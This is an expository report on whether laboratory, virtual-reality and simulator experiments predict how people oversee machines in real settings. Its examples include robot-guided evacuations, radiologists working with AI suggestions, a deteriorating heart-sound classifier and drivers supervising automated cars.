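The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure. People's choice of exit seems to depend on who gives the instructions. In *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment to Assess*, Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested 131 participants in a virtual underground station and found that fire wardens influenced which exit they chose. This influence could vary with how much authority the wardens seemed to have. The wardens were metro staff or firefighters, so the study is only indirect evidence about a robot with "Emergency" on its side.

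These explanations could all be true, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed. The follow-ups do weaken the idea that people would have followed the robot anywhere, whether out of fear, politeness or respect.

### A physical evacuation repeated in virtual reality

Virtual reality is a compromise between online experiments and physical ones with smoke-filled hallways. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2025) tested this approach by repeating an earlier physical study in virtual reality. The researchers preregistered the study, which means they recorded their plan before collecting the data. In both versions, people followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of a nearby, familiar one. Exit choice, evacuation time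 and trust in the robot were similar in both versions. The researchers could also use the virtual data to predict people's paths through the real building, with an average error of 0.42 centimetres.

The physical study appears to be the one at Penn State, which followed the same steps, and not the Georgia Tech experiment with smoke and a robot that had failed. The match between the virtual and physical results therefore doesn't show that virtual reality would have predicted the more surprising Georgia Tech result. The Penn State emergency was also staged. Participants received $50 and didn't know an emergency would occur, but an experimenter triggered the alarms and another person steered the robot. The comparison was between a virtual and a physical imitation of an emergency, and neither put anyone in danger.

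Exit choices are also likely to match when nearly everybody follows the robot. People in headsets might have followed it to finish the session and people in the building to escape, and the percentages would still have matched. Evacuation time and trust are more informative because they could have differed more. Still, the headset seems to have reproduced behavior in the building better than the virtual office, where 29% of people did not follow even a robot that had guided them well.

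### A fire alarm with and without company

Kinateder and Warren's experiment is a harder test of virtual reality, because people's reactions to the alarm varied much more. At Brown University, 150 participants judged whether pairs of pictures matched, supposedly for a study of attention and head movements. Half did this in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. After ten minutes, a fire alarm went off. Some participants were alone, and others had beside them either a passive bystander who glanced at the alarm and kept working or an active one who walked out.

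The experiment built on a study by Latané and Darley (1968), who let smoke into a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two of the researchers' accomplices who ignored it.

| | Left the real room | Left the virtual room |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 17 of 25 (68%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| With an active bystander | 23 of 25 (92%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
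| With a passive bystander | 3 of 25 (12%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |

An active bystander raised the share of people who left by 24 percentage points in both rooms. A passive bystander lowered it by 56 points in the real room but only 12 in the virtual one. The drop was smaller in the virtual room partly because only 36% of people left that room when alone, so the share had less room to fall. But the drop was also proportionally smaller, at a third compared with about four-fifths in the real room.

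The virtual room had relative validity in Blaauw's sense, because both effects went in the same direction as in the real room. By the stricter definition, which requires equal differences, it had relative validity only for the active bystander. The passive bystander's influence in the real room was the largest effect in the experiment, but a researcher who had used only the virtual room could have missed that influence, because a difference between six and nine people out of 25 could easily be due to chance.

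About nine in ten participants in each room rated the alarm realistic or very realistic, but 68% of those in the virtual room thought it was part of the experiment, compared with 20% in the real one. People can find a simulation lifelike and still know that the researcher controls everything in it. Kinateder and Warren point out that nobody took off the headset and left the building, as anyone who believed there was a real fire should have done.

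The researchers said the virtual bystander was a recording of the previous participant, so unlike a real bystander, it could not answer a question or think badly of someone for leaving. If people stay partly because they are embarrassed to look alarmed in front of somebody, a recording should have less effect than a real person. It could still show that leaving was an option, which might explain why the active bystander had a similar effect in both rooms. Kinateder and Warren did not test this explanation.

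An experiment that gives an overseer a virtual colleague could greatly underestimate how much a real colleague who ignores a warning would influence the overseer. The students who worked in pairs in Skitka's flight task had real partners, but the researchers had not told any partner to ignore a problem.

### How far researchers can frighten people

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a dilemma for researchers who stage emergencies: a convincing emergency may make participants panic and hurt themselves, while an unconvincing one produces doubtful data. University review boards must approve such experiments and limit how much danger participants can be led to expect. Waiting for real fires is impractical, but *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) argues that developers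 have an ethical duty to evaluate evacuation robots thoroughly before anyone relies on them.

Asking for informed consent creates another difficulty. Holbrook and colleagues told participants beforehand that the virtual-reality program might include life-threatening emergencies. This warning was fairer to people who would rather not experience a shooting, but it made the attack less surprising. The Penn State researchers kept their alarm a surprise and explained it afterwards, so participants could not agree to it in advance.

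Some researchers are trying to raise the stakes within these limits. Holbrook and colleagues were adding suits that deliver electrical stimulation, so that a virtual injury would cause pain. Participants would have a reason to avoid bad advice even if they knew the gunman was not real. But pain that a person has agreed to and can stop is different from the fear of dying. Few researchers have used even ordinary headsets to study how people respond to social robots. Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler (2026), in *Extended Reality as a Research Instrument in Social Robotics*, searched 6,527 articles and found only 33 studies that met their criteria.

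So nobody knows whether stronger fear would make people more or less likely to follow a faulty machine. Fear might narrow their attention so they see the robot and miss the exit sign, or it might make them unwilling to trust a machine with their lives. Several participants in the maze experiment gave this second reason for refusing the robot, though they were in no danger. Asking people how frightened they are may not answer the question. Kinateder and Warren's participants felt more at risk in the real room than in the virtual one, but their ratings did not predict who would leave.

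Researchers could test whether the smoke made people follow the robot. In the same hallway, participants would meet a robot that had just failed, with smoke for half of them and only an alarm for the rest. This would frighten no one more than the earlier experiments did, but it would not show what people would do if a fire were burning them.

Extreme fear may be the wrong condition to imitate when studying ordinary evacuations. Nayyar and colleagues cite research showing that most people in emergencies move calmly to an exit and few panic. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people often fail to leave when an alarm sounds. A staged alarm that leaves participants mildly worried could resemble the first minutes of many real fires quite well. Such an alarm is a poorer substitute for an emergency in which an overseer can see that people are about to die and has only seconds to act.

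## The same radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory

Breast screening lets researchers compare decisions in a study with decisions at work more directly than staged emergencies do. Nobody can rerun a real emergency, but hospitals keep their X-rays, so a radiologist who judged a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) at work can judge it again in a study years later.

A screening reader looks at mammograms of women without symptoms and decides whether to recall each woman for further tests or return her to routine screening. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. This work resembles oversight because readers search a long series of mostly normal cases for a rare bad one, although the readers in the comparisons of clinic and laboratory were not overseeing an AI.

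### Two comparisons with opposite results

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread in the laboratory mammograms they had already judged in the clinic. The researchers mixed these with mammograms that none of the nine had seen, and included more cancers than radiologists would normally see in a clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and their results in the clinic also varied less from one radiologist to another.

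Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, ran a similar study in New South Wales, Australia. Ten expert readers each reread 200 mammograms that they had reported in the previous five years. Five did so twice, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory set up to resemble it. Both times they could compare each mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. The other five read in the laboratory without the earlier images. Five more people read one of the sets twice in the laboratory, to measure how consistent readers are when nothing changes.

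Soh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. But with only two readings, unrelated ratings give a W of about 0.5. Doubling W and subtracting 1 converts it to an approximate rank correlation, where 0 means no relation.

| Readings compared | Kendall's W | Approximate rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original report and test at the clinic, with earlier images | 0.72 | 0.44 |
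| Original report and test in the laboratory, with earlier images | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Original report and test in the laboratory, without earlier images | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Two identical tests in the laboratory | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The radiologists' test readings matched their original reports almost as well as their readings from two identical tests matched each other. But agreement between the identical tests was only moderate, so a single reading is an imprecise measure of what a radiologist would decide.

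Unlike Gur's radiologists, Soh's readers tended to do better in the test than in their original reports. Soh and colleagues scored how reliably each reader rated cancerous breasts as more suspicious than healthy ones. In 15 comparisons between a reader's original reports and a test, the test score was significantly higher in four and significantly lower in none. The increase seemed to come from higher sensitivity, although the change in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

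*Radiologist Self-training* covers 562 readings of test sets by 335 Australian radiologists. Those who took the tests at their workplace did about as well overall as those who took them at workshops, which suggests that copying the look of a clinic adds little. However, readers in both places knew that they were taking a test and that no patient was waiting for the result.

### Information and scoring

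The two studies gave readers different information. According to Soh and colleagues, the radiologists in Gur's study had software that marked suspicious areas in the clinic but not in the laboratory. We should expect radiologists to do worse without a tool they use at work. In *Systematic review*, Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) describe a study of ultrasound images from inside the digestive tract that supports this explanation. Its two doctors did worse in the research setting than at work, but the gap narrowed when the researchers gave them the patients' earlier information.

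Earlier mammograms also give readers useful information, because a harmless shadow often looks the same for years while a tumour usually changes. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies find that earlier images reduce false alarms but don't help readers find more cancers. Agreement in Soh's study was lowest when readers had no earlier images, but different readers took that version of the test, which may explain some of the difference.

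The studies also scored performance differently. Gur and colleagues compared recommendations to recall a woman, while Soh and colleagues required the reader to pick the correct breast. A reader who recalls a woman because of a harmless mark in her left breast and misses a tumour in her right can succeed on the first measure but fails on the second. But each study used the same rule in both settings, so the scoring is unlikely to explain why readers did better in the clinic in one study and better in the test in the other.

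### Choosing cases by what the reader decided

A more serious problem is that both studies took cases from the readers' own past work. Soh and colleagues chose them by whether the reader had been right. Each set of 200 was meant to contain 10 cancers that the reader had found, 10 that the reader had missed but colleagues had caught, 20 false alarms and 160 healthy women whom the reader had correctly cleared. This selection fixed the reader's clinical sensitivity at exactly 50% in a complete set.

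Such a score is likely to rise on a second reading even if the reader has not changed. Suppose a reader has a 70% chance of spotting each of the 20 cancers on any given day. The clinical record shows only 10 found, because the researchers chose 10 cancers that the reader had missed. A second reading should find about 14, so the reader would appear to have improved in the laboratory. The score would stay at 10 only if the reader always missed the same cancers.

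In Soh's data, the five people who read one set twice were judging cases chosen from someone else's record, which was complete and therefore had a clinical sensitivity of 50%. Their median sensitivity was 70% both times, so much of the test's apparent advantage could come from how the researchers filled the sets.

Selection could have had the opposite effect on Gur's comparison. A clinic knows immediately about the cancers it finds, but learns of those it missed only later, if at all. If a set consists mainly of cancers that the radiologist found the first time, the clinical score will be near 100% and the laboratory score will almost certainly be lower. The radiologists would also look more alike in the clinic, since they would all score near 100% there. How far this explains Gur's result depends on the mix of hits and misses in each set.

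Selecting cases by outcome is a problem for any study of oversight that re-examines an overseer's old decisions. If a bank gave its loan officers their ten worst mistakes to review again, they would probably do better the second time, and the bank could wrongly credit any training they had taken in between. Memory of the old cases is probably a smaller problem. In one mammography study that Boone and colleagues reviewed, seven of eight readers did not remember seeing any of the images before.

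### Can a test identify the weaker readers?

If a hospital wants a test only to show which readers need more training, the test needs only relative validity, which means it ranks readers in the right order. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) compared the test results of 83 American radiologists with their records in clinical practice.

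The radiologists' order on the tests mostly did not match their order in practice. Across all the tests, the rank correlation between the two was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity. The correlations were higher, at 0.46 and 0.24, for tests with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see. They were close to zero for tests with 30 cancers among 109 mammograms. It makes sense that hard cases help, because a tumour that everybody finds cannot separate good readers from poor ones. Miglioretti and colleagues had no clear explanation for why fewer cancers should help as well.

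The tests may be better than these correlations suggest, because the clinical records are unreliable too. Over three years, the radiologists in the main comparison had each read an average of only 26 mammograms from women with cancer. A radiologist who normally finds 87% of cancers, the average in practice, could easily score 7 percentage points higher or lower on 26 cases by chance, so even a perfect test would not match these records closely. The test images were also worse than those in a clinic, because the researchers had scanned old films for radiologists to view on ordinary computers.

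### What a recall means when cancer is rare

Prevalence is the share of cases that contain what the reader is meant to catch. Up to 10% of Soh's test cases had cancer, compared with about 0.7% of women at screening. As in the breast-cancer question that the Nairobi students answered, this difference changes how likely a recalled woman is to have cancer, even if the reader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

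Take a reader who recalls 80% of women with cancer and 10% of healthy women. The share of recalled women who have cancer is

(0.8 × *p*) ÷ (0.8 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the prevalence.

| | Test set | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 10,000 |
| Women with cancer | 20 | 70 |
| Recalled, with cancer | 16 | 56 |
| Recalled, healthy | 18 | 993 |
| Share of recalled women who have cancer | 47% | 5% |

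Nearly half of this reader's recalls are correct in the test, compared with about one in 19 at work. The reader would also recall more than 10% of women screened, while Australian standards aim to keep recalls below 10% at a first screening and below 5% at later ones. A sensible reader would therefore demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman at work than in the test, and would miss more cancers as a result.

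When half the machine's outputs in an experiment are wrong, an overseer can reject every doubtful one and usually be right. At work, errors are rare, so nearly all the doubtful outputs may be correct.

### Do readers miss more when cancer is rare?

In 2003, Gur's group tested the effect of prevalence with 14 radiologists and a collection of 1,632 chest X-rays. Varying the share of abnormal images from 2% to 28% had no significant effect on how well the radiologists distinguished them from normal ones.

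That result does not rule out an effect on missed cases. The researchers measured performance by the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold. A radiologist who becomes more reluctant to report anything will miss more abnormalities and raise fewer false alarms, but can stay on the same curve. The lowest prevalence was also about three times that of cancer in breast screening. Boone and colleagues describe a smaller experiment from 1996 in which six radiologists looked for blood clots in the lungs. Their sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% when the share of patients with clots rose from 20% to 60%.

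Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested readers at a prevalence much closer to that of real screening. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing any case that seemed out of place. Nine months after the last case, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory in about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

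| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The pattern was the same when Evans and colleagues counted only the six radiologists who took part in both stages.

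This study avoids the selection problem in Gur's and Soh's studies. The researchers chose the cases before the 14 radiologists read them in the clinic, so they could not select cases by whether the clinical reading was right or wrong, which would have fixed the clinical score in advance. The study is the best evidence here that professionals can look more vigilant in a laboratory than they are at work.

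The comparison is weaker evidence that rarity was the cause, because the setting changed along with the prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated with what they took to be real patients, and that people searching for other rare things also miss more and raise fewer false alarms. But the consequences of a recall could produce the same pattern. A recall in the clinic frightens a woman and takes up a colleague's time, while a recall in the laboratory has no such effects, so a reader there may as well recall anybody who looks doubtful.

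A change of threshold may not be the whole explanation either, because the radiologists also seem to have told cancers from healthy tissue better in the laboratory, perhaps by searching each image more thoroughly. In the usual model of such decisions, the suspiciousness of healthy and cancerous images follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under this model, if the radiologists had only become readier to recall women, they would have had to recall about 42% of healthy women to miss only 12% of cancers. They recalled 27%. This comparison is rough because the study included only 50 healthy women.

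Researchers could separate the effect of cancer's rarity from the effect of the setting by running the whole experiment in the laboratory at 1% prevalence, but Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists would have to read thousands of normal mammograms. Raising the prevalence in the clinic to 50% would also be impractical, because the radiologists would realise at once that something was wrong.

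### Wrong advice from a simulated AI

AI mistakes are another rare thing for radiologists to catch, but experimenters usually make them common. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. According to a press release from the journal's publisher, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (RSNA, 2023), the first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

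The radiologists had to assign each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The 11 inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions also made the five very experienced radiologists less accurate, but their accuracy fell less, from 82% to 45.5%.

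These percentages compare different mammograms, so some of the gap could be because the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to read. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer. For example, two of the categories both mean that the woman does not need a recall, so confusing them would not change what happens next.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study that looked at missed cancers directly. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancer. This fits Skitka's conclusion from the flight task that people who follow a machine's mistake have often not checked the evidence.

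### A heart-sound classifier that got steadily worse

The system in the Dratsch experiment was wrong at a fixed rate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice when a system deteriorated. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced physicians.

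Participants listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first 10 recordings, 60% of the next 10, 50% of the third 10 and none of the last 10. During the last 10, the heartbeat picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that the system had broken down.

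Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The others had to give their own answer before seeing it and could then change their minds. Researchers call this technique cognitive forcing, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people resist bad advice.

Accuracy fell from 81% on the first 10 recordings to 58% on the last 10. There were only two possible answers and the AI was wrong on all of the last 10, so participants overrode 58% of those recommendations and followed the other 42%. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help, as participants who did so were right on 52% of the last 10 recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. People in the drone experiments also committed to an answer and then gave it up when the robot disagreed.

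The initial answers of the participants who answered first remained about as accurate throughout, so these participants had not become worse at hearing abnormal heartbeats. They lost accuracy by changing correct answers. On the last 10 recordings, their first answers were right more than half the time, and the AI contradicted them every time they were right. Yet after the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed.

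Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. That would have been sensible if the claim had still been true. A hospital that tells its staff how accurate a system was in testing could similarly make them slower to notice that it no longer works.

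The experiment probably exaggerates some difficulties and understates others. Doctors normally examine the patient and have other test results, either of which could expose a bad recommendation. But they may be tired and in a hurry. Few systems go from nearly reliable to always wrong within 40 cases, and a slower decline would be harder to notice. Half the recordings were abnormal, so participants had far more chances to catch an abnormality the AI had missed than they would when screening healthy people.

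### Screening trials with working AI

Trials in clinics have had much better results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two people. AI support cut the amount of reading staff had to do by 44%.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
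|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, matter because they include those that the readers missed. The final analysis found that their rate was no worse with AI than with standard reading. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

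MASAI measured what happens to patients in ordinary screening, so a health service deciding whether to use such a system should rely on it more than on any of the experiments with wrong advice. Those experiments address a different question, and their results do not conflict with MASAI's. The very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment were right 82% of the time with good advice and 45.5% with bad advice. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, their overall accuracy is about 71%. If only 1% are wrong, it is nearly 82%. The radiologists are equally likely to follow a wrong suggestion in both cases, but wrong suggestions are so rare in the second that they hardly affect the average.

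A good overall result therefore does not show that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. For example, two hospitals might each screen 100 women with cancer. In the first, the AI flags 85 of them, and the radiologists recall 80 of those and none of the other 15. In the second, a weaker AI flags 72, and the radiologists recall 68 of those and 12 of the other 28. Both hospitals find 80 cancers, but the radiologists catch none of the cancers the AI misses in the first hospital and 43% of them in the second. If a software update damaged both systems, the first hospital would have much less protection.

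To tell such hospitals apart, researchers need to know what the AI recommended for each cancer and what the reader then did. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives part of this breakdown for a system in which an AI was the first reader and a person the second. In 1,760 readings, the second reader missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these. It had correctly flagged the other 13, but the reader dismissed its warning. These numbers leave out the cancers that the AI missed and the reader caught, so researchers can't use them to work out how often the reader corrected the AI.

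Measuring that in ordinary screening takes a very large number of women. With AI support, MASAI recorded about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, found either at screening or later. If an AI failed to flag 15% of these, a radiologist would meet such a cancer about once in every 800 women. Evans's results suggest that readers may be worse at finding something so rare than a laboratory test would indicate. An experiment with 12 wrong suggestions in 40 has far more AI errors than real screening, so it could understate the share of the AI's errors that working radiologists miss. Hospitals can get more evidence by planting test images among real ones, as Evans and colleagues did.

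The benefit may also change with years of use. Sánchez reports a randomised trial of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, in which AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Another study measured this share when doctors worked without AI, and it fell from 28.4% before they began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. That study had no randomised control group, so something else may have caused the fall. If the doctors did lose some skill, they would be less able to find what the AI missed, and an experiment lasting one afternoon could not have detected the loss.

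## Supervising an automated car in simulators, on test tracks and on roads

Researchers have tested drivers of automated cars in simulators and on closed tracks, and have filmed them for weeks on their own journeys, so driving research covers a range of settings from the laboratory to ordinary use.

The driver's job depends on the kind of automation. In assisted driving (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must oversee it continuously, watching the road and stepping in when the car gets something wrong, often without a warning from the car. Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist work this way. In automated driving (Level 3 and above), the driver may read or play a game until the car issues a take-over request, usually a sound and a message.

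Researchers most often measure take-over time, which runs from the request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, reviewed 129 studies, almost all in simulators. The average was 0.87 seconds in one experiment, where drivers braked after a red stop sign appeared, and 19.8 seconds in another, where they responded to a request that counted down from 60. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment. Drivers get no such practice before their first real emergency, so averages from repeated trials probably underestimate how long they would take to respond.

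### Taking back control in a simulator and in a Tesla

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, made one of the few direct comparisons between a simulator and a road. Twenty-six people sat in the body of a Jaguar in front of a projected motorway, and 12 others drove a Tesla Model S on English motorways with Autopilot on. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a computer voice asked them to resume control or told them automation was available. The researchers asked drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe, so none of the requests was urgent.

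| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to resume control | 4.56 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Slowest time to resume control | 25.75 seconds | 15.41 seconds |
| Median time to hand control to the car | 4.20 seconds | 3.18 seconds |

The simulator lacked absolute validity, because drivers took about a second and a half longer to resume control in it than on the road. Drivers may have responded faster on the road because a mistake there could kill them. But simulator drivers also had to find a button on a touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard, whereas Tesla drivers could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk beside it. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra training that the insurance required, and had used other driver-assistance systems before. A safety driver sat next to them, which may have made them more attentive or more relaxed.

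Eriksson and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the road, since earlier studies of other tasks in cars had found gaps of similar size. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the people, the controls and the setting all changed together.

They nevertheless claim strong relative validity. To support this, they matched each Tesla driver with a simulator driver of the same sex and similar age and experience, then randomly removed surplus observations so that both drivers in a pair had the same number. They pooled the times for each setting and sorted both lists from shortest to longest. The correlation between the sorted lists was 0.97 for resuming control and 0.96 for handing it over.

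### What sorting does to a correlation

These correlations do not mean that drivers who were slow in the simulator were also slow on the road. Suppose five people take back control once in each setting, with these times in seconds:

| Driver | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 2 |
| E | 10 | 1 |

The fastest driver in the simulator is the slowest on the road, and the correlation between the two columns is −0.82. Sorting the road times into ascending order (1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 seconds) makes each exactly two seconds shorter than the simulator time beside it and raises the correlation to 1.

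Two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly, because both rise from beginning to end. A very high correlation shows that the two distributions have similar shapes, here with many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. Eriksson and colleagues sensibly recommend that carmakers plan for the slow drivers in the tail instead of the average driver. A simulator can show that the tail exists, but not which drivers are in it. No analysis of this experiment could have tested whether the same drivers are slow in both settings, because different people drove in each.

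A similar shape doesn't establish relative validity in Blaauw's sense either, since relative validity concerns the direction of an effect. One difference in the experiment can be compared across settings. In the simulator, drivers took longer to resume control than to give it up (4.56 against 4.20 seconds), but on the road they took slightly less time (3.08 against 3.18). The difference on the road is too small to count as a reversal, but it doesn't support the claim. A better test would have some drivers hold a phone in both settings, to see whether it slowed them in both.

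Other comparisons suggest that a simulator can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues (2019) found in *Validation of a driving simulator for research into human factors issues* that 20 people gave similar ratings of their willingness to resume control in a simulator and on the road, though it is easier to say one would take over than to do it. *Practical Considerations Towards A Common Understanding Of Driving Simulator Validity* (2024) reports that findings on people's acceptance of assisted driving depended on how well the simulator reproduced the car's motion, and Eriksson's simulator did not move at all. In *Mind the Gap*, 25 people drove through simulated copies of scenes that drones had filmed on German motorways. They braked realistically when another car cut in, but the simulator's validity varied with the manoeuvre. They drove the car themselves,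 so the result may not extend to supervising an automated one.

Some researchers now make more limited claims about what their simulator results show. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator study of partly automated driving, presents its results as preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation, "not as generalizable findings about human-automation interaction".

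### Traffic cones on a test track

On a test track, participants are in a real, moving car, and researchers can still control what happens and when. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, used a test track to check the simulator finding that people who have just taken over from automation react later and swerve or brake harder than people who have been driving all along.

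Seventeen Volvo employees followed another car around a track near Gothenburg. During the automated stretches, a second driver steered from the back seat so that the car appeared to drive itself, and the employees played a game on a tablet. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, the car signaled them to take over. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed a narrow path through traffic cones.

Nobody crashed, and drivers began steering slightly earlier after automation than when driving manually. But they drove a little faster, and their peak acceleration was about 1.2 to 1.3 times that of manual driving, compared with 1.7 to 3 times in the earlier simulator studies. After the longer stretch, four of the 17 drivers failed to switch off the automation at the first attempt because they did not hold down two buttons long enough, a problem that a better design could fix.

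Pipkorn and colleagues think that simulators probably exaggerate the after-effects, but they say the timing of the request to take over could also explain the difference. On the track, the request came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones were visible. In the simulator studies, it usually came just as the obstacle appeared, so drivers had to put down what they were doing, find the wheel and avoid a crash all at once. The track drivers were also travelling at 60 to 70 kilometres an hour instead of over 100, and had practised with the cones beforehand. Any of these differences could have made the track look safer. Only an experiment that uses the same procedure in both settings could separate them from the effect of the simulator.

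The choice of scenario creates a further bias. Pipkorn (2022) points out in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* that researchers can ethically stage some critical events only in a simulator. Simulator studies would therefore contain more crashes than track studies even if people drove identically in both.

### Crashing into an object in plain view

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, asked 76 people to supervise a highly reliable assisted car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object about three seconds ahead. The assisted car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

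The researchers had told drivers that they were responsible for safety, that the car had limits, and that they might have to deal with things such as objects in the lane (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*). They had also reminded drivers to watch the road whenever their attention wandered. Thirty of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this did not make them respond any sooner. Some of the others crashed without touching the wheel.

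These crashes are omission errors, but the drivers had the evidence in front of them, whereas many of the errors in Skitka's flight task came from a failure to check. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and all of them reported high trust in its ability to handle the object. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, when drivers who had just hit something had a reason to say they had relied on the car.

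The 28% figure is a poor predictor of how often drivers would crash on a road. The object was a garbage bag or an inflatable car, and a safety driver sat in the back seat, so participants who trusted the researchers to keep them safe had less reason to intervene than a driver on a motorway. The experiment is better evidence that a driver can have both eyes on a hazard and both hands on the wheel and still wait for the car to deal with it, a problem that many safeguards ignore.

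In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the event on the same track with 48 Volvo employees. Some had steered for half an hour while cruise control managed the speed. The others had ridden in an apparently automated car that asked them to take over before the inflatable car came into view.

| Previous 30 minutes | Notice before reaching the object | Crashed |
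|---|---|---|
| Supervising an assisted car (Victor and colleagues) | No request | 21 of 76 |
| Steering, with automatic speed control | No request | 0 of 15 |
| Riding in an automated car | Request 9 seconds before | 0 of 17 |
| Riding in an automated car | Request 18 seconds before | 0 of 16 |

All 21 crashes occurred among the 76 supervisors who got no warning, and none among the 33 people who received a take-over request. If the request made no difference, the chance of that split would be about 1 in 5,000. The warned drivers did better even though they, unlike the supervisors, had been free to ignore the road. Those who got 18 seconds' notice often began braking before they could see a reason to brake.

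The table also shows that the 15 people who had been steering all avoided a crash, although they received no take-over request. That group is small, but a result so different from the supervisors' would occur by chance only about once in 75 times. When the object appeared, everyone in the three groups without a crash was steering and knew it. Only the supervisors could believe that the car would handle the object. A take-over request both alerts drivers and makes clear that they have to steer, and the comparison can't show which of these matters more. The comparison also combines two separate experiments with different participants.

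Like the two studies of nurses, these experiments had very different results in nearly the same setting. Moving from a simulator to a test track may therefore matter less than whether the car alerts the driver to take over. The reaction times in *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, are consistent with this, since take-over alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter take-over times.

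Most of the research covers the easier case, in which the car prompts the driver to take over. According to TU Dresden (2022), fewer than 10% of published papers dealt with failures in which the car gave no prompt. The average finding about take-overs is therefore a limited guide to assisted cars, because it mostly describes drivers whom the car had told to act, while an assisted driver often has to notice the problem alone.

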